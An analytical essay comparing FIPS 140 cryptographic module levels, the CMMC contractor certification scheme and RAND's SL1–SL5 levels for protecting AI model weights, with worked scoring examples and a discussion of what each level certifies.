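Authentication can't stop an authorised administrator from misusing a key. Level 3 offers a partial remedy called split knowledge, in which two or more people each carry part of a key. To split a key K between two people, the owner generates a random string R of the same length, gives R to one person and gives K ⊕ R to the other. (The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match.) Each part alone reveals nothing about K except its length, but combining the two with ⊕ gives back K. Split knowledge is optional at Level 3, because someone can instead enter the key in encrypted form or through a protected channel, so one disloyal administrator might still control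 it.

**Software integrity.** Before a module starts work, it checks whether anyone has altered its code. The simplest approved method is a hash, a short fingerprint that the module calculates from the code and compares with a stored value. Someone who can replace the code may also be able to replace the stored fingerprint. A message authentication code is harder to forge because calculating it requires a secret key, but the module has to hold that key to do the check. With a digital signature, the vendor signs the code using a private key that never has to enter the module, and the module checks the signature using a public key. Levels 3 and 4 accept only digital signatures.

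A signature shows that the code is what the vendor supplied, but that code may be faulty. Infineon's flawed key-generation library was genuine, so a chip that used it could have passed this check every time it started.

### How one weak area sets the level

The overall level is the lowest of the area ratings:

overall level = min(rating in area 1, rating in area 2, …, rating in area 11)

Areas without graded requirements take the overall level. FIPS 140-2 used this rule, and NIST kept it in the 2009 draft. Consider two invented hardware modules:

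| Area | Module A | Module B |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | 4 | 2 |
| Roles, services and authentication | 2 | 2 |
| Software and firmware security | 3 | 2 |
| Every other area | 3 | 2 |
| **Overall** | **2** | **2** |

Suppose a thief steals Modules A and B from a data centre. Cutting into Module A erases its keys, but cutting into Module B only breaks a seal, which won't stop a thief who already has the module at home. Both modules are still Level 2 overall, because the password that Module A's administrators share keeps it from rating higher. A buyer can find the difference only in the separate ratings, which appear in each module's published security policy.

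Using the lowest rating makes sense against an attacker who can choose any route, since a stolen administrator password would work equally well on either module. It is less useful when the module's surroundings already block one route. The rule also treats a Level 2 rating in one area as equal to a Level 2 rating in another, although the standard has no common unit for comparing a breakable seal with a shared password. The European safe standard's resistance units and the Common Criteria attack potential points have faults, but they do put different obstacles on one scale.

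Software modules can't go above Level 2, however well they are written, because the operational environment requirements have no Level 3 or Level 4 for software that runs on a general-purpose operating system. The computer's owner can change that system after certification, and the module's keys are in the computer's ordinary memory. The physical security requirements are optional for software, and a program can't by itself detect that someone has opened or drilled into the computer's case. Dell's BSAFE module for Java programs, for example, is certified at Level 1. It can use the same ciphers as a Level 4 appliance, but it depends on the computer around it for physical protection.

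### When a FIPS level included an EAL

FIPS 140-2 did allow software to reach the upper levels, at least on paper. It did so by requiring a Common Criteria evaluation of the operating system:

| FIPS 140-2 level | Operating system for a software module |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any, with one operator at a time |
| 2 | Evaluated at EAL2 |
| 3 | Evaluated at EAL3, with a protected path to the operator and a written model of its security policy |
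| 4 | Evaluated at EAL4, with the protected path |

A higher EAL or an "equivalent evaluated trusted operating system" was also acceptable. A module's level, a measure of protective strength, thus depended partly on the EAL, a measure of how thoroughly a product had been examined. The rule applied only where the owner could change the software, so a sealed device with fixed firmware could reach Level 4 without any Common Criteria certificate. At EAL4, independent evaluators read some of the operating system's source code, so they might have done this for one Level 4 module and not for another.

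FIPS 140-3 no longer requires a Level 2 software module to run on an operating system with an EAL, as Corsec's *FIPS 140-3* notes. The operating system must control access and keep an audit log. This is more practical for vendors, because a Common Criteria certificate covers one fixed configuration and operating systems change often. It also suits the United States, which no longer uses EALs. But buyers lose an independent examination of the software that the module depends on.

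### Evidence that grows with the level

A FIPS level is usually said to measure the strength of a module's protections. This describes the physical security area well, since each level there adds something an intruder has to defeat, but it doesn't suit life-cycle assurance, which mostly concerns how the vendor develops the module and what the laboratory receives.

Laboratories receive annotated source code, or the equivalent hardware designs, from Level 1, which is much lower on the scale than in Common Criteria. From Level 2, programmers must write software in a high-level language, which is easier to review than machine-level code. Level 3 requires automated version control and tests of both individual components and the whole module. At Level 4, programmers must also state what must be true before each component runs and what will be true when it finishes. For a component that erases a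 key, the second statement might be that every byte of the key's memory is zero.

The non-invasive security area, the main addition in FIPS 140-3, covers attacks like EUCLEAK. At Levels 1 and 2 the vendor documents its countermeasures and their effectiveness, while at Levels 3 and 4 the standard calls for tests of whether they work. The level in this area therefore measures assurance rather than strength, since two chips with identical countermeasures could have different ratings if only one has passed the tests.

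The environmental requirements work the other way round, moving from evidence to mechanism. At Level 3, a vendor can rely on test results showing that the module withstands extreme temperatures and voltages, but at Level 4 the vendor has to add protective circuitry.

FIPS 140-3 fits the usual account better than FIPS 140-2 did. At Level 4, the older standard required a formal mathematical model of the module's security policy and an informal proof that the model matched the description of the module's functions. NIST removed the model from the 2009 draft, and atsec's summary of the final requirements does not include it. FIPS 140-3 also drops the EALs. Its top level adds mechanisms, including multi-factor authentication and protection against induced faults.

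The laboratory also has a different job from a Common Criteria evaluator, because it tests only whether a module meets the listed requirements. ISO/IEC's *Test requirements for cryptographic modules* (2017) sets out the test methods and the evidence that vendors must supply, and aims for objectivity and consistency between laboratories. None of the eleven areas is an open-ended search for weaknesses like Common Criteria's vulnerability analysis, so a module can meet every requirement and still have a flaw that no requirement covers. Cooper and Schaffer acknowledge that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

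The tests required for a given level can also change. Modules often make keys from physical noise, such as tiny electrical fluctuations. Until the end of 2026, guidance listed in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* strongly recommends evaluating these noise sources under several operating conditions, and after that it requires it. A Level 3 certificate from early 2026 may therefore rest on less testing than one from late 2027.

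### What the level leaves out

No FIPS level specifies which attackers a module should stop. Cooper and Schaffer give hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples, but they apply these to the standard as a whole, not to individual levels. FIPS 140-2 describes Level 3 as having a "high probability" of detecting physical intrusion and Level 4 a "very high" one, without giving figures. A safe's grade, by contrast, measures how much work a skilled team needed to open it.

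The level also doesn't reflect what the keys protect. According to Cooper and Schaffer, the main goal of a security system is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. That gain depends on the data, yet a module has the same level whether its keys protect a gym's membership list or the weights of an advanced AI model.

FIPS 140-3 leaves the choice of level to the user, who should consider the application and its surroundings. The working group behind the original 1994 standard considered data ranging from low-value administrative records to data that protects lives, and surroundings ranging from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected place. NIST's draft recommends Level 1 where the surroundings provide the physical and network security, and describes Level 4 as useful where nothing else protects the module. A Level 1 module in a guarded vault could thus be safer than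 a Level 3 module in a public kiosk.

Data protection can depend heavily on what lies outside the module's boundary, as a case from 2010 shows. The German security company SySS found a way into encrypted USB drives from SanDisk, Verbatim and Kingston without breaking their cipher, AES with 256-bit keys. According to Dark Reading's *Secure USB Flaw Exposed* (2010), SanDisk located the flaw in a program on the user's computer that handled the password, not in the drive's hardware or firmware.

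Some of the drives had FIPS 140-2 certificates at Level 2. Nextgov's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) lists FIPS editions of SanDisk's Cruzer Enterprise and Verbatim's Corporate Secure as certified, and the affected Kingston drives as uncertified, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reports that all the affected drives were certified. Kingston recalled three ranges of drives, while SanDisk and Verbatim issued software updates.

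NIST initially attributed the fault to the software authorising decryption, rather than to the module it had certified. On this view the certificate was accurate, and buyers had read too much into it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier similarly summed up buyers' reasoning as "This crypto thingy is certified, so it must be secure" in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*.

But the buyers' mistake was understandable. Level 2 requires the module to authenticate its operator, and software that decides whether to decrypt the data is relevant to security. If that software was outside the boundary, the boundary was arguably in the wrong place. NIST said it was investigating whether the certification process needed to change. A higher physical security rating would not have helped, because erasing the keys when someone drills into the drive does not stop an attacker who can trick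 the program on the computer into unlocking it.

### FIPS 140-2 certificates after September 2026

FIPS 140-2 certificates remained active long after the new standard appeared. NIST's schedule allowed agencies to use these modules in new systems until 21 September 2026, after which the certificates would move to a Historical List. Agencies should not choose new purchases from that list. Allison's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* points out that the modules keep running, and AMP's *FIPS 140-2 Expiration Date* says the change does not automatically make existing installations unusable.

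A module's protections do not change when its certificate moves to historical status, so the status does not mean the module is weak. But an old Level 4 certificate is not equivalent to a new one, because the older module may lack multi-factor authentication and the newer one may have been designed without a formal model.

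## CMMC: how sensitive the information is

Under CMMC, the US Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, sets the level a contractor must meet in each contract. This differs from FIPS 140-3, where the user of a cryptographic module decides which level to buy. The department chooses the CMMC level mainly according to which of two kinds of information the contractor will handle.

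Federal Contract Information (FCI) is information not meant for the public that the government provides, or a firm produces, under a contract for a product or service. It would include the delivery schedule for a batch of army boots, but not the details needed to process the payment. Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is more sensitive. It is unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect, such as technical drawings of a missile part.

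### How officials choose a level

A contract that involves only FCI requires Level 1, and one that involves CUI requires at least Level 2. At Level 2, some contractors may assess themselves and others have to hire an outside assessor. Under guidance the department issued in January 2025, this depends on the subject of the CUI. A firm needs an outside assessment if it handles CUI from the "Defense" group in the US National Archives' register of CUI categories. That group includes technical information with military uses and information about naval nuclear propulsion. For other CUI, such as personal or financial records, a self-assessment can be enough.

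The same guidance reserves Level 3 for a small number of programmes. Officials should consider it when the CUI concerns a breakthrough or unique technology, when a single system holds a great deal of CUI, or when an attack on one system would leave the whole department vulnerable. These criteria go beyond the sensitivity of any one document. For example, a thousand drawings that would each need Level 2 on their own might need Level 3 once one firm stores them together.

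A contractor that shares the information with subcontractors has to pass the requirement on, but the level they need can be lower. When the main contractor needs Level 3, a subcontractor that handles CUI for the same contract normally needs only Level 2 with an outside assessment, unless officials ask for more. The lower requirement leaves an opening for attackers. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Model Overview* (2024) notes that they also target the small firms lower in the supply chain.

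| Result | Information | Measures | Who assesses | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (Self) | FCI | 15 | The firm | 1 year |
| Level 2 (Self) | CUI outside the defence group | 110 | The firm | 3 years |
| Level 2 (C3PAO) | CUI in the defence group | The same 110 | An accredited private assessor | 3 years |
| Level 3 (DIBCAC) | CUI in the most critical programmes | The 110 and 24 more | The government's own centre | 3 years |

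C3PAO stands for CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organization. The contractor chooses and pays it, as a developer does with a Common Criteria laboratory. DIBCAC, the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, is part of the department. A contractor must pass a C3PAO assessment at Level 2 before DIBCAC will assess it for Level 3. At every level, a senior official of the contractor must affirm each year that it still complies.

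As of December 2026, only part of CMMC is in force. The Department of War suspended the requirements for outside assessment and Level 3 in July, so contracts can require only the two kinds of self-assessment. The department supplements these with selected assessments by its own staff.

### What a firm has to do

The 15 requirements at Level 1 come from general federal procurement rules and are basic precautions, such as checking who is logging in. Level 2 uses all 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a publication for organisations outside the federal government that hold CUI. Level 3 adds 24 requirements from SP 800-172, the supplement to SP 800-171.

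| Area | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Authorised users and devices only | Separation of duties, least privilege, monitored remote access | Only equipment that the firm owns or issues |
| Authentication | Verify each user or device | Multi-factor login, password rules | Systems verify each other before connecting |
| Training | None | Security risks, signs of insider threats | Advanced attackers, practical exercises |
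| Equipment and software | None | Inventory, approved settings, control of changes | Automatic detection of unauthorised components |
| Incident response | None | Procedures, reporting, tests | A security operations centre that runs day and night |

Separation of duties means that no employee can carry out a sensitive task alone, and least privilege means that employees have only the access their jobs require.

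Many of the requirements let the firm decide how strong a measure to use. Level 2, for example, requires a limit on failed login attempts but doesn't set the number, so one contractor might lock an account after three wrong passwords and another after ten. FIPS 140-2, by contrast, set a maximum probability that an attacker could guess the password within a minute. At Level 3 the department sets more of the details itself, such as how often staff need training.

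A contractor can seek a level for its entire network or only for an enclave, a separate part of the network where it keeps the protected information. An enclave is cheaper to secure and easier to inspect. But if an engineer emails a drawing to a colleague outside the enclave, the drawing ends up on a system that nobody assessed.

### Scoring an assessment

Another NIST publication, SP 800-171A, breaks the 110 requirements into 320 smaller statements. The assessor checks these by reading documents, interviewing staff and testing equipment. A requirement is met only if every statement under it is true. For multi-factor login, for example, the firm must identify its privileged accounts, such as those of administrators, and use more than one factor for all access to those accounts and for network access to all other accounts.

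The score starts at 110 and falls with each gap:

score = 110 − sum of the weights of the unmet requirements

A requirement has a weight of 5 if failing to meet it could let an intruder exploit the network or carry off CUI. It has a weight of 3 if the effect would be specific and confined, and 1 if it would be limited or indirect. There are 44 requirements that can cost 5 points, 14 that cost 3 and 51 that cost 1. The remaining requirement is a written security plan, without which no assessment can go ahead. A firm that had the plan and nothing else would score

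110 − (44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1) = −203

Consider two invented firms:

| Unmet requirement | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Lock idle screens | −1 | |
| Rehearse the response to an incident | −1 | |
| Train staff to notice insider threats | −1 | |
| Separate duties | −1 | |
| Use FIPS-validated encryption | −3 | |
| Use multi-factor login | | −5 |
| **Score** | **103** | **105** |

Firm A passes conditionally. It has more than 88 points, which is 80% of the maximum, and all but one of its gaps have a weight of 1. The other gap is in encryption. Firm A encrypts its CUI with a module that has no FIPS certificate (a certificate at any FIPS level would do), so it loses 3 points rather than 5, and an exception in the rule lets it fix the problem later. It has 180 days to close all five gaps and pass a second assessment of them. If it misses the deadline, its status expires.

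Firm B fails despite its higher score because a firm can't postpone a five-point requirement. The rule makes sense here, since a single stolen password might let an intruder into Firm B's network.

CMMC's point values are harder to justify when the thief is an employee. Separation of duties, training on insider threats and control over where CUI travels are worth only one point each. A firm could lack all three and still pass conditionally. A company worried about an engineer copying its model weights would probably rank these requirements much higher.

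A final Level 2 result requires a firm to meet all 110 requirements, with some allowance for temporary problems. For example, an urgent security patch might change a firm's encryption software so that it no longer matches the FIPS-certified version. The assessor can still count the requirement as met if the firm is managing the problem under a written plan. Level 3 adds 24 requirements worth one point each. A conditional pass requires at least 20 points, and the firm must already meet seven specific requirements, including having a security operations centre.

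### What the certificate records

The sensitivity of the information determines which CMMC level a contract requires, but a firm can hold a level without holding any sensitive information. A machine shop might pass an outside assessment at Level 2 in the hope of winning defence work, before anyone has sent it a controlled drawing. Its certificate would show that an assessor found 110 measures in place. Of the four parts of a levelled scheme, sensitivity belongs to the selection rule, while the certificate covers the required measures and evidence.

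Level 2 also shows how a scheme can separate the protections it requires from the evidence that they are in place. The self-assessed and outside-assessed versions require the same protections and differ only in who has checked them, so "Level 2" alone doesn't tell you whether an outsider has looked at a firm's systems. In the defence procurement rules, *204.7501 Definitions* lists seven possible results for the three levels, because it counts each type of assessment separately and distinguishes conditional from final results.

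In 2024 the department estimated that a small firm would spend about $37,000 on a Level 2 self-assessment and its annual affirmations, and about $105,000 if it had to use an outside assessor. An outside assessment gives better grounds for believing that the protections exist, but it doesn't add any protections. The department's guidance therefore calls for the same protections for a drawing of a missile part as for an agency's financial records, but more proof that they are in place.

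The first version of CMMC, published in 2020, had five levels and also graded how well a firm had established its security routines, for example whether it had written them down and reviewed them. This is the "maturity" in the scheme's name. The Defense Department dropped the maturity grades when it announced a simpler version in 2021.

### The attacker at Level 3

Levels 2 and 3 both protect CUI, so the type of information can't fully explain the difference between them. Before the suspension, the department described Level 3 as protection against "advanced persistent threats". The eCFR rule defines these as adversaries with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources" who combine methods such as hacking, physical intrusion and deception, keep trying over a long period, and adapt to the defence.

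The extra measures are suited to defending against such an attacker. SP 800-172 assumes that a determined intruder may get in, so it aims to limit the damage as well as keep intruders out. A Level 3 firm must search its network for undetected intruders and, at least once a year, arrange a penetration test, in which experts try to break in.

But Level 3 doesn't certify that the firm can stop these attackers. The attackers are a reason for choosing certain measures, and nobody has to show that the measures work against them. A firm meets the penetration test requirement by holding a test, even if the testers break in. A Common Criteria product, by contrast, fails if the evaluators can break it too easily for its level.

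"Advanced persistent threat" could also cover both a well-funded criminal group and the most capable intelligence service in the world, though RAND puts these in separate classes. The two lower CMMC levels don't specify an attacker.

### When firms grade themselves

Contractors have reported scores for their own systems since 2020, and a few of these scores have turned out to be far too high. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told the company that the true score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct its entry until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

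In the same year, the Georgia Institute of Technology paid $875,000 to settle a dispute that was partly about scope. The US Justice Department alleged that the university had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that didn't exist, and that a laboratory doing defence research had gone without antivirus software. The settlement did not determine whether these allegations were true.

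Prosecutors tend to pursue the worst cases, so MORSECORP's error of 246 points can't be typical. But the department's Inspector General had found a more general problem in 2019, when auditors visited a group of contractors and found gaps in basic measures their contracts already required, such as multi-factor login and strong passwords. The department announced CMMC that year to rely less on contractors' word.

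The department has checked few contractors since. DIBCAC had assessed 357 organisations by October 2024, according to the introduction to the eCFR rule. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that about 80,000 firms were expecting to need an outside assessment under the phase that the department has now suspended. In a survey published in October 2025 by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, only 1% of contractors felt fully prepared for an outside assessment. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes more recent surveys by CyberSheath and the software company Kiteworks, which suggest that contractors' confidence has risen faster than their ability to prove compliance. Both companies gain if contractors worry about compliance, so their surveys are weaker evidence than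 the Inspector General's visits.

Outside assessment also depends on having enough private assessors. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the department had no documented plan for a shortage. Officials said they could waive the assessment requirement, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat its purpose.

### Does CMMC reward paperwork?

Contractors have long complained that CMMC rewards firms for producing documents. A firm needs a written plan explaining how it meets each requirement, another for any gaps, and records to show the assessor. When the department published the rule in 2024, it replied that assessments "verify the implementation" of security standards. An assessor who follows SP 800-171A can watch an administrator log in as well as read the login policy. Defence contracts required the 110 measures before CMMC existed, so on this view the scheme mainly checks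 whether firms have done what they had promised.

In July 2026 the department largely agreed with the critics. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced the suspension and blamed CMMC for "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, has since said that "Compliance doesn't equal security", according to SimIS's *Pentagon CIO on CMMC Reform*. Davies objects that CMMC tests a firm at one point in time, and wants security checks that keep pace with the threat. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments supported the pause.

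The Cyber AB, the private body that accredits CMMC assessors, replied that an industry-led market is "the converse of bureaucracy". It accepted that the scheme needed fewer duplicate documents and more consistent interpretations of the requirements. Its members' business depends on outside assessments, but the admission about inconsistency is awkward for it, because a certificate is worth less if another assessor might have reached a different result. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department who helped to create CMMC, also defended the scheme in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), arguing that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard.

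Davies is right that a firm can pass an assessment in March and misconfigure a server in April, but the suspension leaves firms with only a self-assessment every three years, which has the same weakness. They still have to meet the 110 requirements, write the security plan and report a score. Most of them no longer face an outside assessor who might find that the score should be −142.

Cost is a better argument for the pause. A machine shop with ten employees may well give up defence work rather than pay $105,000, and the department then loses a supplier without making any drawing safer. The department may also have had little choice. Poireault reports that Dave Schroeder of the University of Wisconsin–Madison suggested too few contractors would have been ready by the November deadline. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's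 task force had outlined several short- and medium-term reforms by late October.

### Information without a label

CMMC's selection rule works only if officials label information correctly, and contractors complain that officials label it inconsistently. SC Media reports that the department is considering how to deal with this. If one office marks a drawing as CUI and another sends out a similar drawing unmarked, two firms with equally sensitive files could have to meet different levels. The firm with the unmarked drawing might not know that it has anything to protect.

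Most model weights fall outside these categories, which is a bigger problem. FCI and CUI both depend on a connection with the government. If an AI company trains a model with its own money and sells access to the public, its weights are normally neither, however much harm a thief could do with them. The same company might need Level 2 for drawings it holds under a small defence contract. Congress has pointed to CMMC as a basis for securing AI that the department buys, but that would still leave out models with no defence customer.

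The criteria for Level 3 fit weights much better than the legal categories do, because the weights of a leading model are a breakthrough technology concentrated in one file. A selection rule for weights could use similar criteria regardless of who owns the information. But it would be harder to apply. A defence official can look up a drawing's category in a register, whereas somebody would have to test a new model to find out what a thief could do with it, and might have to revise the answer as people discovered new uses for the model.

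## RAND's SL1 to SL5: which attackers should be stopped

RAND separates the attackers that CMMC Level 3 groups together as "advanced persistent threats". *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 report that introduced SL1 to SL5, sorts attacks into five classes, estimates which methods of theft each class could manage, and chooses protections to match. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts for it, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, six government security specialists and two people who work on insider threats.

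### Five classes of attack

RAND calls the classes "operational capacities", or OC1 to OC5. This table condenses the definitions:

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
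| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, including spying and physical break-ins | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
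| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

A class describes an operation, and one organisation can run operations of several classes. An intelligence service might run a standard operation against one AI company and a top-priority one against another. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful that matter most to them. A company that can stop OC4 operations therefore can't assume it is safe from the countries that run them. If its next model is valuable enough, the same government may try much harder, and the existing protections may no longer be adequate.

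The budgets look small for the number of people. An OC4 operation employs 100 people for a year:

$10,000,000 ÷ 100 = $100,000 per person

Salaries alone could use up most of that budget. But the budget covers only the one operation, and a state reuses hacking tools it already owns, so it pays much less for each further attack than the full cost, which includes developing the tools. RAND gives this as a reason to distrust the common practice of judging a system by what it would cost to break in.

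OC3 only partly fits the rule that each class can do everything the classes below it can. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate, but may already be able to log in to the systems that hold the weights. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment. The necessary measures only partly overlap, and SL3 includes both sets. A company that can stop every outside hacker but not its own researcher has therefore not reached SL3, much as one weak area limits the overall rating of a FIPS module.

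### From attacks to measures

RAND's researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, in nine categories that range from running unauthorised code to bribing staff. They included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it in a real attack, or if several experts reported uses that were not public. For newer methods, such as some that exploit AI models themselves, they required only that most of the experts who commented thought the attack likely.

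The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score represents the chance that a single operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average.

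The scores determine where each protection first appears:

level of a measure = lowest n for which OCn scores above 1 on the attack that the measure counters

Five of the vectors show how this works:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Level under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and exploiting a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
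| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

A zero-day is a software flaw that the developer and other defenders don't yet know about. A side-channel attack, such as EUCLEAK, recovers a secret from a computer's physical behaviour.

Side-channel attacks score 1 for the three weaker classes and 2 for OC4, so the rule puts protection against them at SL4. Accordingly, the measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum for SL4, which it calls a "benchmark", include keeping computers that hold weights away from windows, thin walls and untrusted devices. But the stronger protections appear only at SL5. They include a shielded facility like those used for secret intelligence, random noise and delays on outside connections, and calculations that take the same time whatever the values of the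 weights.

The rule can't produce this split, because it depends only on where the score first rises above 1. The split came from a later stage, when RAND revised the benchmarks through repeated consultation with the experts and considered how measures interact and what would happen if one failed. Side-channel attacks were among the vectors the experts disagreed on most. If the score for OC3 had been 2 instead of 1, the rule would have put the first protections at SL3.

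The later stage matters most at the top of the scale. At least 36 of the 38 vectors score above 1 for OC4 or a weaker class, so the rule by itself assigns almost nothing to SL5. One exception is a military takeover of the company's premises, for which the SL5 benchmark includes multiple armed guards. Most of the difference between SL4 and SL5 therefore depends on the experts' judgement of how much better the strongest attackers are at attacks that weaker ones can also attempt.

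The scores are rough in other ways too. RAND counts eight vectors in its text as probably infeasible below OC4, but its table contains at least nine. RAND also expects the assessments to understate the threat, because capable states are likely to have methods that none of the experts had heard of.

### What each level claims

The levels use the same five classes, but their wording varies:

| Level | What RAND claims for the system |
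|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the top such institutions |

A system at SL1 through SL4 will probably stop all or most of the attackers its level is meant to stop. For SL5, which covers the strongest attackers, RAND makes the much weaker claim that someone could reasonably argue the system would stop them. In Common Criteria, by contrast, assurance rises with the level.

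RAND doesn't attach a probability to "likely", or specify how many attacks the system should survive. Suppose that a system stops 95% of OC4 operations, and that 20 of them target it over several years. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The system would be likely to stop any one operation but also likely to lose its weights over many. Real attempts aren't independent, since both sides learn from failures, but repeated attempts still make theft more likely. RAND makes the same point about its feasibility scores, which describe a single operation. An SL has no equivalent of the resistance units in the European safe standard.

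### Independent layers and limits on data

The benchmarks cover five settings, from training a model to running it on a customer's own computers. Each level's benchmark includes everything in the levels below it. SL1 consists of ordinary precautions, such as multi-factor login and installing software updates within two weeks. SL2 requires good industry practice throughout the company. The company must keep weights on servers, never on laptops, and have an accredited outside firm test the system. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

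From SL3, the measures increasingly restrict the company's own staff:

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Security team | At least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger | About 100 | No new figure |
| People with access to weights | Extensive screening every six months | A reliability programme like that for US nuclear weapons personnel | Nobody uses the system alone |
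| Premises | Two locked doors or checkpoints on every public route to the machines | No phones or laptops near the weights | Armed guards, frequent searches for bugs and drill holes |
| Data that can leave | Less than 1% of the size of the weights a year, for one type of access | 5% a year over all network connections | 50 GB a month from the isolated network, by any route |

**Layers.** A layer counts as independent only if the company believes that it would hold even after an attacker had completely defeated all the others. Suppose an attacker has an even chance of getting through each one. The chance of getting through all of them is

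- SL3: (1/2)² = 25%
- SL4: (1/2)⁴ ≈ 6%
- SL5: (1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.4%

The multiplication works only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off all eight, a thief only has to bribe that administrator. To guard against this, RAND proposes testing each layer separately and treating the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system's security. RAND adds layers at higher levels because stronger attackers have more zero-days, but it gives no calculation for the numbers two, four and eight.

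**Limits on outgoing data** can make the weights take years to send out while still letting the model's answers through, because the answers are short pieces of text and the weights may fill terabytes. At SL4 the limit has to be physical, such as a low-capacity cable, so that someone who takes over the software can't remove it.

For a model whose weights fill one terabyte (1,000 GB), the limits work out as follows:

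| Level | Limit per year | Time to copy all the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 1% × 1,000 GB = 10 GB | 100 years |
| SL4 | 5% × 1,000 GB = 50 GB | 20 years |
| SL5 | 12 × 50 GB = 600 GB | 20 months |

The three figures cover different things, although the limit seems to get looser as the level rises. At SL3, the limit applies only to researchers who run their own code on the weights over a connection. They can instead use software that the security team has checked for ways to extract the weights, or work in an isolated room that no electronic storage may enter or leave. The SL4 limit covers every network connection and still applies at SL5. The SL5 figure also covers disks and paper that people carry out of the isolated network, and several people have to review and approve these items. A fixed number of gigabytes protects large models much better than small ones, and it equals 5% a year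 only for a model of 12 terabytes.

A thief also might not need the full file. Developers usually store each weight with more precision than the model needs, so a copy with four bits per weight could still perform well. For some models, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND advises companies to assume the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size. On that assumption, someone who used the whole SL5 allowance could steal the one-terabyte model in two months.

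RAND acknowledges that the SL4 threshold needs more research, and its examples for SL3 are inconsistent. It suggests allowing each approved researcher 1 GB a month. At that rate, one researcher could remove 12 GB of a one-terabyte model in a year, which exceeds the 1% limit, and RAND's example allows 50 such accounts.

### Measures borrowed from other schemes

If the SL number records only a class of attacker, the required measures should be free to vary. In practice, RAND fills in part of each benchmark with measures from existing schemes:

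| Level | Source of the measures | What the source covers | What RAND leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3 | Sensitive information held by government contractors | The CMMC assessment |
| SL4 | FedRAMP High | Cloud services for US government agencies | The certification |
| SL4 | SLSA Level 3 | Records of how developers built their software | Nothing, as RAND knew of no formal verification |
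| SL5 | Protection equivalent to Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI) | Highly classified US intelligence | Government accreditation |

RAND borrows security measures from other schemes without requiring the assessments that go with them. A company can follow the rules for secure intelligence facilities without an official inspecting the building, and adopt CMMC's Level 3 measures without passing the Defense Department's assessment. This is consistent with RAND's statement that its benchmarks are not a compliance regime, but it means that companies need little evidence that they have taken the measures.

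A company's claim to meet one of RAND's levels has some substance, because testing is one of the required measures and becomes more demanding at higher levels. At SL3, an elite outside team receives the source code and an employee's login details, and tries to break in. At SL4, people and software inside the protected area try to smuggle data out. But the company commissions these tests itself and doesn't have to show the results to a regulator, a customer or anyone else before calling its system SL3.

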